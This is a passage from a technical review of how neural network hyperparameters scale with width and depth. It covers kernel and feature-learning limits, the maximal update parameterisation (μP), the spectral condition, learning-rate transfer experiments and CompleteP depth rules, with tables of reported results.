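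They illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. The test consists of analogies. The vector for "man" minus that for "woman" plus that for "queen" should point towards "king". The network has one hidden layer without a nonlinearity, which made it possible to compute the infinitely wide feature-learning network exactly. Its finite versions used the same parameterisation. The accuracies, in per cent, are for two extracts from Wikipedia:

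| Network | text8 (71,291 words) | fil9 (142,276 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| Width 1,024 | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| Infinite width, feature learning | 43.31 | 56.45 |
| Infinite width, kernel | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros follow from the theory, because with frozen random vectors the answer is a random draw from the vocabulary. The example is also the worst case for a fixed kernel, since the network receives each word as a separate symbol and a random network treats "king" and "queen" as no more alike than any other pair. Images suit a fixed kernel better because similar pictures already have similar pixels.

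The results were less one-sided in a second experiment, where the network kept its pretrained output layer and had to recognise handwritten characters, choosing among five after seeing one example of each. The kernel limit of a linear network reached about 42 per cent accuracy, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but the feature-learning limit still beat it by a wide margin.

### Linearised and ordinary image classifiers

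If real networks were close to the kernel limit, replacing them with their linearisations would cost little accuracy. Chizat and colleagues tried this with two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, widened seven- or eightfold. To linearise them in practice, they multiplied the output by α = 10⁷ and checked that each ReLU unit was active on the same inputs before and after training. The accuracies are in per cent:

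| Network | Training, lazy | Training, ordinary | Test, lazy | Test, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times as wide | 61.0 | 99.9 | 61.7 | 89.7 |
| ResNet, 7 times as wide | 55.0 | 99.4 | 56.7 | 91.0 |

These gaps of 28 and 34 points overstate the value of learned features. The lazy networks could not fit their training images, which Chizat and colleagues trace to a badly conditioned kernel. They report that a linearised network designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4 per cent, and that two linear methods with fixed features reached 82.3 and 84.2. The ordinary networks beat the best of these by only 5 to 7 points.

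Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, asked when during training a network leaves its initial kernel. They trained a 20-layer residual network normally for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then linearised it and continued training the linear model. Switching at epoch 0 is ordinary kernel training. Switching three or four epochs later cut the final error to a third or less of what kernel training gave. Linear models switched between epochs 30 and 90 matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

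The kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs, then slowly and steadily. Fort and colleagues found the same pattern in other convolutional networks. A linear model can therefore describe the later part of training quite well if it uses the kernel the network has learned by then.

The full network's advantage over the linear model might have come from large learning rates, since the kernel theorem assumes small ones. Fort and colleagues repeated the comparison with the lowest rate at which the full network still converged. The advantage remained if they switched to the linear model in the first few epochs, but disappeared if they switched later. Lee and colleagues had found that a residual network closely matched its linearisation, but their network had 1,024 channels, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that networks of ordinary width are too narrow to be lazy at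 the start of training, even when the steps are small.

### Cross-entropy and larger learning rates

Most developers use something close to SP, which should either freeze the features or blow up the output, yet their networks train stably and learn features. The best learning rate also tends to fall more slowly with width than 1/n, often like 1/√n. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) tested three possible explanations in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*.

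The first possible explanation is that weight changes and activations might be less aligned in real training than the theory assumes. Haas and colleagues measured this alignment in transformers trained with AdamW. The alignment weakened during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches, so it could not account for a discrepancy of √n.

Another candidate is the catapult effect, in which a learning rate that is initially too high raises the loss and pushes the network into a flatter region, where that rate is safe. Haas and colleagues showed that in a two-layer linear network with squared loss, SP still needs a learning rate of order 1/n despite this effect.

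The explanation they support is the choice of loss. With squared loss, the derivative with respect to the output is f − y, where y is the target, so an output that is 100 times too large produces a gradient 100 times too large, and the next step increases the error. With cross-entropy, the loss used for classifiers and language models, the derivative is the softmax probability minus the target. Each entry lies between −1 and 1 however large the logits become, so exploding logits don't feed back into the hidden layers.

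For SGD in SP with a learning rate proportional to n^(−c), this produces an intermediate regime that squared loss lacks:

| Exponent c | Logits | Hidden features | Training with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Bounded | Change vanishes | Stable and lazy |
| Between ½ and 1 | Grow like n^(1−c) | Change like n^(½−c) | Stable |
| ½ | Grow like √n | Change by a constant amount | Stable, with feature learning |
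| Below ½ | Explode | Explode | Unstable |

The third row is consistent with Yang and Hu's dichotomy, which covers only parameterisations with bounded outputs. They exclude the others as being of no practical interest, but many networks used in practice seem to be among them.

Haas and colleagues tested the prediction on perceptrons with up to 16,384 units per layer. The largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/n with squared loss and as 1/√n with cross-entropy in deep networks. The explanation also implies that cross-entropy should greatly outperform squared loss in SP, but only slightly in a parameterisation whose outputs stay bounded. Eight-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved this way.

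The network learns features at c = ½, but the first layer's features change by only about 1/n, so that layer is effectively frozen in a very wide network. The logits are also four times as large at width 4,096 as at width 256, and in the infinite-width limit the network memorises a training example after a single step. Haas and colleagues suggest this could partly explain why networks are often overconfident.

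### Language models

Haas and colleagues' evidence for language models comes from learning rates and update sizes in GPT-style models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With SGD, both the best and the largest stable learning rates fell like 1/√n, as in perceptrons. With Adam, the result depended on whether the normalisation layers had trainable scales. Without them, the largest stable rate fell roughly like 1/n, as expected when each hidden update adds n aligned terms. With them, the best rate fell only like 1/√n. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the scales, which need larger steps in wide models for the same reason as the input layer.

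Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, disagree with Haas and colleagues about alignment. In a transformer that rescales its weight matrices to a fixed norm before every step, they found weights and activations only partly aligned. Their rule scales the hidden layers' learning rate as n^(−3/4), so going from width 256 to 8,192 reduces the rate 13-fold, compared with 32-fold under full alignment. In 80,000-step runs, this rule kept the best learning rate nearly constant across widths, somewhat more successfully than the rule based on full alignment. The two groups used different architectures, and Haas and colleagues' measurements covered a much shorter stretch of training, so both may be right about their own models.

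Width varies fourfold across the K2-Horizon models, but the product of peak learning rate and width stays between 0.77 and 1.23. The learning rate therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to width, which under Adam should keep hidden features moving by a similar amount at every width. This suggests that the widest model is no closer to the lazy limit than the narrowest. The evidence is indirect, because the K2 Team chose the rates for good training and the product doesn't measure how well aligned the updates were.

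### A limit that badly scaled networks approach

The kernel regime is therefore a poor account of how successful networks learn. Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks with the usual initialisation become lazy, but conclude that the ones that perform well are far from that limit. One reason is that networks can train long enough for small changes to accumulate. Yang and Hu's theorem assumes a fixed number of steps as width grows, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps at width 6,144.

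A guarantee that training will succeed does not require lazy training either. Earlier proofs that wide networks fit their data usually kept the weights near their initial values so that the kernel stayed well conditioned. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent with added noise converges without that restriction. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays large enough even as the weights move away from their initial values, and in the paper's experiments with SP the network's derivatives did change from their initial values. The theorem is still far from practice because it assumes squared loss and requires the width to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples.

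The kernel limit is more useful for describing what bad scaling does. Chizat and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a small network with three hidden units, on inputs with 100 dimensions. When they scaled the output by 1/√n, where n is the width, wider networks became lazy and generalised poorly. When they scaled it by 1/n, the test error stayed close to zero as the width grew.

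## The maximal update parameterisation

In the standard parameterisation (SP), no single learning rate lets a very wide network learn features and keep its output bounded. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) achieves both by giving different layers different initial weights and learning rates. It is called "maximal" because every layer's features change as much as they can without growing without bound with the network's width.

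Developers use μP mainly for hyperparameter transfer. They tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one, where a search would take too much compute. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Command A among the language models trained with variants of μP.

### Rules for each layer

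μP makes two demands. Every entry of a hidden activation vector should have a size of order 1 at any width n, and a training step should change it by an amount of order 1. The logits should also stay bounded. ("Order 1" only means that the size doesn't depend on n. A change of 0.01 per step qualifies if it is about 0.01 at every width.) Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η, so one can find the rules by counting the terms in each sum.

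Hidden weights keep SP's initial variance of 1/n. Each hidden unit sums n terms, so a fully aligned Adam step changes that sum by ηn, and the hidden learning rate η must therefore scale as 1/n.

The embedding selects one vector for each token, without such a sum. The vector's entries start at size 1 and move by about η at any width, so the learning rate stays the same. This also applies to biases and normalisation scales, which each act on a single entry.

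Each logit is a sum of n products, so the output head's learning rate also scales as 1/n. Its initial weights must be smaller than in SP, where feature changes of order 1 can together shift a logit by order √n. Initial weights of size 1/n (variance 1/n²) reduce this shift to order 1. Equivalently, a developer can initialise the weights at size 1, keep their learning rate constant as n grows, and multiply the logits by 1/n.

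μP divides attention scores by the head size d instead of √d, because training correlates queries and keys, so their dot product can grow like d. This changes how scores scale only if a developer widens the heads. If the wider model has more heads of the same size, the divisor stays the same.

### From width 256 to width 8,192

μP specifies how settings change with width, but not their values at any particular width. A developer therefore picks a base width at which μP and SP coincide. The table takes 256 as the base, a learning rate of 0.001 and four attention heads that grow with the model:

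| Quantity | Width 256 | Width 8,192, μP | Width 8,192, SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Initial size of a hidden weight | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Hidden learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000031 | 0.001 |
| Initial size of an output weight | 0.063 | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
| Output learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000031 | 0.001 |
| Divisor of attention scores | 8 | 256 | 45 |
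| Largest shift of a hidden unit's sum in one step | 0.26 | 0.26 | 8.2 |
| Shift of a logit if every feature moves by 1 in its favour | 16 | 16 | 90 |

The last two rows follow from the others and show that neither shift grows with width in μP. The initial logits shrink from about 1 to 0.18, but this is harmless because training soon determines their values.

Adam's constant ε can interfere with these rules. A hidden weight's gradient shrinks like 1/n in μP, and once it is as small as ε, Adam no longer normalises it properly. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports significantly better results after correcting this, and proposes a version of Adam that needs no ε.

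### The spectral condition

The rules depend on the optimiser. Under SGD, the hidden learning rate stays constant and the embedding learning rate grows in proportion to n, because SGD doesn't normalise the gradients. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) replaced such lists of rules with one condition on the spectral norms of the matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

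A vector with n entries of size 1 has length √n. A layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs should therefore turn a vector of length √n_in into one of length √n_out. The condition is that the weight matrix W and its update ΔW both have

spectral norm = Θ(√(n_out/n_in))

To see why this is enough, let h be the layer's input and Δh the change that earlier layers have made to it. The layer's output then changes by

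ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh

If h and Δh have lengths of order √n_in, none of these terms can be longer than order √n_out. The same argument applies to the next layer. The change could be much smaller than this bound if the matrices barely stretch the vectors they multiply. Yang and colleagues rule this out for a batch of one example, where ΔW is a column vector times the row vector h, so it stretches h by exactly its spectral norm.

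The condition reproduces the Adam rules. A hidden matrix is square, so its norm should be of order 1. Random entries with variance 1/n give a norm of about 2. An update that stretches only one direction has norm 1 if its entries have size 1/n, which gives the hidden learning rate. At width 8,192, an update with entries of 0.00012 has a norm similar to that of an initial matrix with entries of 0.011. For a single logit, the norm should be 1/√n, so the n output weights should each have size 1/n. An embedding's input is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is 1 rather than √n_in. The embedding matrix's norm should therefore be √n_out, which gives token vectors with entries of size 1.

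Muon, an optimiser for hidden matrices introduced in 2024, fits this view because it controls the spectral norm of each update directly. Adam controls the size of each entry, but the spectral norm also depends on the pattern of the entries. An n × n update whose entries are all ±η has norm ηn if they are perfectly aligned and about 2η√n if their signs are random, a 45-fold difference at width 8,192. Muon takes a running average of the gradient and sets all its singular values to approximately 1. For a square matrix, the result is nearly orthogonal and has norm about 1 at any width, so η can stay constant as width grows. For other shapes, multiplying by √(n_out/n_in) gives the required norm.

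An orthogonal update also changes every vector by the same fraction of its length, so its effect doesn't depend on alignment. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this makes Muon and the related optimiser Scion a promising alternative to μP, though their experiments used only AdamW.

Neither the spectral condition nor the standard list of rules covers every architecture. Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, cite earlier work in which both failed for Mamba, a model that carries a recurrent state from token to token. Gated Delta Networks, which are also recurrent, normalise queries and keys to length 1. Their entries then have size 1/√n, and so does the layer's output unless it is multiplied by √n. Liu and Gu also derived unusual learning rates for the gates, which scale as 1/√n for the gate matrices and √n for certain single parameters. With these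 changes, the best learning rate transferred across widths, while in SP it did not.

### Evidence for transfer

*Tensor Programs V* reported the first large tests in 2022. In perceptrons trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 in SP but stayed the same in μP. In a German–English translation test, settings tuned on a quarter-width model made the full model diverge in SP. In μP, they gave a median BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 35.33, compared with 35.00 from tuning the full model directly with the same amount of computation.

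The best-known result is for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. The researchers tuned its settings on a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, using 7 per cent of the compute needed to train the large one. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original GPT-3 settings, and its benchmark scores were comparable to those of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers acknowledge two flaws in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of position encoding, and the μP model trained in 32-bit arithmetic because it often diverged in 16-bit. The experiment therefore shows that a search using relatively little compute can find good settings for a large model, but not how much of the improvement came from μP.

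Transfer also has a practical requirement that the theory did not explain. The best learning rate must settle at a smaller width than the loss does, since otherwise the small model would be as good as the large one. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best rate converges. It covers deep linear networks trained by gradient descent on squared loss, with the first and last layers fixed. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate:

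f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_Lη^L

where L is the number of trained matrices. As the width n grows, φ₁ tends to a constant, while each φₖ with k above 1 shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(k−1)/2). The starting output f₀ also vanishes, because μP makes the output weights small. In the limit, f is proportional to η, so the loss is a parabola in η with a fixed minimum. For a single training example with input entries of size 1, the minimum is at η = 1/L. At finite width, the best rate differs from its limit by about 1/√n.

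Hayou also proved convergence for later steps and showed that in SP the best learning rate tends to zero. The theorem assumes gradient descent, under which μP and SP use the same learning rate for these matrices and differ only in the output weights, so it doesn't cover the 1/n rule for Adam.

### The embedding learning rate

Lowering SP's single learning rate in proportion to 1/n already satisfies μP's rule for hidden layers. The two schemes then still differ in the embedding's learning rate, the normalisation layers' learning rate, the initial output weights and the attention divisor. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested what these four differences add by training GPT-style models with all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

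They measured transfer in three ways: how well a simple formula predicted the final loss from width and learning rate, whether a wrongly chosen learning rate raised the loss more or less as width grew, and what loss they estimated each combination would reach at very large width. SP came close to μP on the last two measures, but its prediction error was about three times as large because runs near the best learning rate were unstable.

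Keeping the embedding's learning rate constant across widths was enough to make SP match μP. Lowering that rate as 1/n in μP, a 16-fold cut between widths 128 and 2,048, brought the instability back. Raising the rate early in an SP run removed the instability. Lowering it during a μP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the gap was larger when the switch came earlier. Kalra and Barkeshli have no full explanation for why a layer that trains too slowly destabilises the others.

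The other differences mattered less, with the partial exception of attention. Adding μP's attention divisor to SP, or removing it from μP, made errors in the learning rate more harmful at larger widths. This is puzzling, because every head had 64 entries, so the two divisors differed by the same factor of 8 at every width. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and each setting used one random seed.

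Everett and colleagues had already found nearly the same recipe. They trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using three optimisers and four parameterisations. All four parameterisations allowed transfer once each type of layer had a suitable learning rate, which contradicts the argument in *Tensor Programs V* that only μP should. With Adam, they got their best results, better than μP's, by combining SP's initial weights with a constant learning rate for the embedding and rates proportional to 1/n elsewhere.

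The disagreement is about how closely changes in the features align with the weights that multiply them. μP uses small output weights to guard against strong alignment. If alignment is weak in real training, SP's larger output weights are harmless. Alignment also determines how quickly the hidden-layer learning rate should fall as the width n grows. Everett and colleagues derived a rate of 1/n for full alignment and 1/√n for none, which means a 32-fold or a 5.7-fold reduction between widths 256 and 8,192. In many of their settings, the earlier theory would have excluded the best-performing exponents.

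They also found that the constant in front of each layer's learning rate substantially affects performance. μP does not specify these constants, but developers can tune them on small models and reuse them on larger ones.

### Weight decay and the loss of alignment

μP's hidden learning rate assumes that alignment lasts, and Kosson and colleagues found that in language models it mostly does not. Their argument starts from weight decay, which in the usual AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step. Suppose that the weights have total length w, and that each step adds an update of length u in a random direction. The update adds u² to the squared length, and the decay removes about 2ηλw². These effects balance when

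u/w = √(2ηλ)

Late in training, the relative size of an update therefore depends only on the product ηλ. If μP lowers η 32-fold and λ stays the same, relative updates become 5.7 times smaller, as intended. The developer can instead keep ηλ constant by raising λ 32-fold, a method known as independent weight decay. Relative updates then end up equal at both widths, which cancels the reduction μP was designed to produce. Yet in LLaMA-style models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay.

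They attribute this to batch size. An update averages the gradients of B tokens. In a network of width n, a token's own gradient is fully aligned with its activations, while each of the others contributes about 1/√n as much, with a random sign. Together the others contribute about √(B/n) times as much as the token's own gradient, which is about 23 times for their batch of 1,048,576 tokens and width of 2,048. The update then acts on the activations much as a random matrix would, so its effect no longer grows with width as μP assumes. In the first steps, the gradients of different tokens are similar, so alignment is high and μP's small updates are appropriate.

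On this account, μP with independent weight decay works mainly as an extra warmup. To test this, Kosson and colleagues removed μP's learning-rate scaling and changed the warmup instead. A linear warmup over half the run did not restore good transfer. An exponential warmup from the μP rate to the full rate did restore it, though it could need tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates. They still consider μP with independent weight decay practical.

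Other measurements of alignment suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues found that updates to perceptrons of width 300 stayed well aligned even with large batches, and Haas and colleagues found that alignment depended little on width over about 2,000 batches of transformer training. The experiments of Kosson and colleagues are closer to the long runs for which developers need transfer, so they are stronger evidence here.

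Independent weight decay is not a complete solution either. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that the best learning rate failed to transfer both with the usual form of weight decay and with one fixed value of the independent form. Only the best pair of learning rate and decay appeared to transfer. Kalra and Barkeshli obtained reliable transfer without any weight decay in their most stable models, and found that decay could not fix the least stable ones.

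The experiments varied different layers, which explains some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding's learning rate constant throughout and varied the scaling of the hidden and output layers. Kalra and Barkeshli did the reverse. Each group could be right that the component it varied was decisive.

### Learning rates fitted to smaller runs

μP's derivation holds the dataset and the number of training steps fixed while width grows. Developers usually train larger models on more data. At a constant number of tokens per parameter and a fixed batch size, the number of steps grows roughly like n². Kalra and Barkeshli found that in this setting weight decay made transfer less robust, and they leave the correct scaling of weight decay open.

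An alternative is to find the best single learning rate for several small SP models and fit a formula to the results. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters and obtained

η ∝ N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by 22 per cent.

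They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with settings transferred by μP from a 2-billion-parameter model. The fitted rate gave better benchmark results at both sizes. After a final phase on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2 with μP. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8 and 40.6.

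This comparison tests more than μP's width rules, because the transferred settings also relied on separate rules for weight decay and training length, and for depth in the larger model. An error in any of those rules would make μP look worse. Still, the result shows that a developer who can do a set of small runs may do better with one fitted learning rate than with a full set of transfer rules.

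Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding, router, hidden layers and output head, and gained almost nothing. Their fitted models kept the same proportions, so their widths probably differed by less than a factor of two, and a single rate can suit all layers over that range. The result therefore need not conflict with the importance of the embedding's rate. The models also normalised queries and keys, which kept attention logits from growing with width in SP.

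The K2 Team also used SP with a fitted rule. In its sweeps over small dense models, the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of parameters active for each token, excluding the embedding and output head. N grows 27-fold from the smallest to the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, so the rule predicts a 5.2-fold reduction in the learning rate. The actual peak rates differ by a factor of 5.7. Counting only active parameters is reasonable for mixture-of-experts models, since the best rate showed no consistent trend when the team increased the number of experts from 4 to 128 while keeping two active.

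At constant depth, N grows like n², so this rule lowers the learning rate like 1/n, as μP does for hidden layers. But it also lowers the embedding's learning rate, which μP keeps constant. The 375B model's embedding therefore trained at a learning rate 5.7 times lower than the 0.9B model's. Kalra and Barkeshli connect this mismatch with instability, but no two K2-Horizon runs differ only in the embedding's learning rate, so they cannot confirm the connection.

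The K2 Team did not use independent weight decay either. It kept λ at 0.06 for the four mid-sized models, so ηλ fell along with the learning rate. The larger of these models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter, and slower decay had worked better in that case in the team's small experiments. After normalisation, the loss curves of all four models were nearly identical, so a fitted rule can give consistent training across sizes without μP.

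The N^(−1/2) rule also combines the effects of width and depth. If depth grows in proportion to width n, N grows like n³ and the learning rate falls like n^(−1.5), faster than μP requires for width alone. The width rules do not determine whether the added depth justifies the faster decrease.

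## Scaling depth

The width rules of μP keep the number of layers fixed. A deeper network raises two further questions: how much each residual branch should contribute, and whether the learning rate should change. Most of the theory concerns blocks of the form

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) Fₗ(hₗ)

where L is the number of blocks, Fₗ is a branch whose output has size about 1, and α is a fixed exponent. Most researchers place α between 1/2 and 1, but they disagree about which end of that range is better.

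### The range of α

At initialisation, the random contributions of the L branches add up to about √L × L^(−α), which stays bounded only if α is at least 1/2.

The gradient barely changes from one block to the next, so training updates push the residual stream in similar directions, and their effects add up in proportion to the depth L. To keep the total change at a constant size, each block can shift the stream by only about 1/L. Because the branch's output is multiplied by L^(−α) before it joins the stream, the output itself can change by about L^(α−1). Adam's steps have a fixed size, so its learning rate for the weights inside the blocks must also scale as L^(α−1). If α were above 1, this rate would grow with depth and the activations inside the blocks would eventually blow up.

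For 64 blocks, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| Quantity | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch multiplier | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Sum of all initial contributions | 1 | 1/8 |
| Change in the stream from training one block | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Change in the stream from training all blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Change in one branch's own output | 1/8 | 1 |
| Factor on Adam's learning rate | 1/8 | 1 |

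At α = 1/2, the change inside each block shrinks as the network gets deeper, to 1/32 at 1,024 blocks. Each block becomes lazy, although the stream still learns features. At α = 1, the change inside each block stays the same size, but the blocks' random initial contributions fade. The two sides disagree about which loss does more harm.

### Feature diversity and the case for α = 1/2

In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued for α = 1/2 and called the resulting rule Depth-μP. The branch multiplier scales as 1/√L. The learning rate also scales as 1/√L with Adam, but stays constant with SGD because the multiplier already shrinks the gradients.

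The K2 Team's fitted N^(−1/2) rule has the same form as the Adam version because N is proportional to n²L, but a fit to the parameter count cannot show how much of the decrease is due to depth.

The argument for α = 1/2 is based on feature diversity, which measures how much the features change between nearby blocks. If two points in the network are separated by a fraction ε of its depth, their features differ by about √ε when α = 1/2, like two positions of a random walk, but by only about ε at any larger α, like two points on a smooth curve. In a network of 1,000 blocks, features ten blocks apart (ε = 0.01) therefore differ by about 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Yang and colleagues call the smoother network redundant, because neighbouring blocks do nearly the same thing and so waste parameters.

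Diversity also depends on whether the nonlinearity comes before or after the weights. Neighbouring blocks receive almost the same gradient from above. If a block computes φ(Wh), the gradient for W includes the slopes of φ, which differ from block to block. The absolute value function has slopes of +1 and −1, which makes the blocks' gradients nearly uncorrelated, and it greatly improved the training loss of deep networks. If a block computes Wφ(h) instead, neighbouring blocks receive similar updates. The learning rate still transferred across depth with this design, but adding layers beyond 8 brought no improvement.

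These experiments used residual perceptrons of width 256 on CIFAR-10, with one matrix per block and up to 1,024 blocks. At α = 1/2, the best learning rate settled near 0.001 from 64 blocks onward, and the training loss kept improving with depth. At α = 1, the best learning rate rose with depth and the loss was worse. Both values of α have well-defined infinite-depth limits in which the network learns features, so such a limit does not guarantee that the best learning rate transfers across depths.

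Setting α = 1/2 could fail if training made the blocks similar. In a network with one unit per layer, 64 blocks that all had weight 1 would multiply the signal by (1 + 1/8)⁶⁴, or about 1,900, compared with (1 + 1/64)⁶⁴, or about 2.7, at α = 1. Yang and colleagues argue that random initial weights and the lower learning rate keep the blocks from becoming this similar. Their argument does not cover looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly, so *Loop-μP* (2026) treats the multiplier and learning rate for these models as a separate problem.

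### Lazy blocks with two matrices

The case for α = 1/2 is weaker for transformers, because each of their branches contains more than one matrix. Suppose a branch multiplies its input by two weights that both start at 1. If training changes each weight by d, their product changes by 2d + d². Linearising the block keeps 2d but drops d², which comes from the two changes acting together. At α = 1/2, d is about 1/√L, so the ratio of d² to 2d falls from 1/16 at 64 blocks to 1/64 at 1,024. At α = 1, d stays near 1, so the ratio is about 1/2 at any depth.

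Yang and colleagues observed this change in networks with two matrices per block. With 2 blocks, they could double the learning rate and keep similar performance by dividing the branch multiplier by 4, because performance depended on the product of the two changes. With 1,024 blocks, they had to divide it by only 2, because the changes now added. Rescaling both settings with depth cannot turn one relation into the other, and the best settings did shift with depth. For the same total number of layers, networks with two-matrix blocks also trained worse than those with one-matrix blocks. Longer training closed the gap in a ReLU network but not in one that used absolute values and LayerNorm.

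They argue that no choice of multiplier and learning rates can fully solve this problem. If the weight changes inside a block are as large as the initial weights, the network is either unstable or lacks feature diversity. α = 1 therefore remains an option if the loss of feature diversity is acceptable.

Their test on transformers, with about 4 billion training tokens per run, did not favour a single rule. Halfway through training, the best learning rate was nearly independent of the depth L, but by the end it scaled roughly as 1/√L. The branch multiplier made little difference. They concluded that the 1/√L rule could be useful but would probably be brittle, and that measuring how the best learning rate changes with size may be more reliable.

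### CompleteP's rules

Blake Bordelon and colleagues used 1/√L (α = 1/2) for convolutional networks and vision transformers in 2023. In 2024 they found that α = 1 allowed better learning in the limit of very deep transformers. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues developed this choice into CompleteP, a full set of scaling rules for pre-norm transformers trained with AdamW. The name refers to "complete feature learning", which requires that no layer becomes lazy with respect to any of the weights before it. In a toy network with two weights per block, the difference from the linearisation shrank as 1/√L at α = 1/2 but persisted at α = 1.

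CompleteP keeps μP's width rules and adds rules for depth. Going from 2 to 128 layers at constant width changes the settings as follows:

| Setting | α = 1/2 | CompleteP (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch multiplier | Divide by 8 | Divide by 64 |
| Learning rate of matrices, biases and LayerNorms in the blocks | Divide by 8 | Same |
| Weight decay λ | Same | Same |
| Adam's ε in the blocks | Divide by 8 | Divide by 64 |
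| Learning rates and ε of the embedding and output head | Same | Same |

The updates to biases and LayerNorm scales add up over L blocks, so their learning rates need the same depth factor as those of the matrices, even though they do not depend on width. Earlier versions of the α = 1/2 rule lacked this factor, and in Dey and colleagues' tests the activations of deep transformers did not stay stable over the first ten steps until it was added. CompleteP does not need the correction because it uses α = 1, which makes the factor 1.

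Weight decay changes a layer's output by about ηλ, and an aligned Adam step changes it by about ηn. To keep these effects in proportion, the rule for weight decay makes λ grow like the width n, as in independent weight decay, with no correction for depth.

Adam's ε has to shrink with the gradients, as it does for width in μP. The branch multiplier scales the gradients inside a block by a further factor of L^(−α), so ε must be scaled by the same factor. In a CompleteP test, scaling ε with depth in this way widened the range of base ε values that trained well. A developer can also set ε low enough to have no practical effect, and Dey and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁶ in their main experiments.

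### Transfer and compute savings

Dey and colleagues tested transfer by training models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same across depths only at α = 1. With μP or α = 1/2, both shifted, and models using the settings tuned for 2 layers did not improve consistently with depth.

These are small models with very short training. In a second test, the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter and weight decay was tuned. The loss then depended much less on the learning rate, but α = 1 still gave the lowest losses at the settings tuned for 2 layers.

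The largest models in the comparison had 1.9 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were outside the embedding and output head:

| Shape | Loss, μP | Loss, α = 1/2 | Loss, CompleteP | Compute saved by CompleteP against μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

CompleteP also raised the average score on downstream benchmarks from 54.3 to 55.2 per cent for the first shape and from 52.0 to 54.3 per cent for the second. The advantage remained in smaller models trained for ten times as long. With 300 million parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, CompleteP's loss was lower than μP's by 0.008 at 24 layers and 0.040 at 125 layers.

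The savings would probably be smaller if μP's learning rate were retuned at 179 layers. Every model used a rate tuned on 2 layers, and Dey and colleagues attribute μP's growing disadvantage to this rate becoming less suitable with depth. The μP rules in the comparison also lacked the common initialisation that shrinks the last matrix of each branch as depth increases. Dey and colleagues estimated the savings from a curve of loss against compute, which they fitted to just three model sizes.

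CompleteP makes more model shapes practical. Earlier work with SP found that a width of about 100 times the depth was best, and many developers adopted that ratio. The K2-Horizon models, for example, have ratios between 53 and 114. Dey and colleagues found that the best ratio was about 60 at their largest model size, with both μP and CompleteP, and lower in smaller models. With CompleteP, a ratio as low as 11.8 kept the loss within 1 per cent of the best value, whereas μP needed a ratio of at least 38.7. Deep, narrow models can suit hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time, but more layers lengthen the delay before each output.

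Extreme depth was not the best choice even with the better rule, CompleteP. The 179-layer CompleteP model had a higher loss than the 32-layer μP model.

### Other optimisers and normalised transformers

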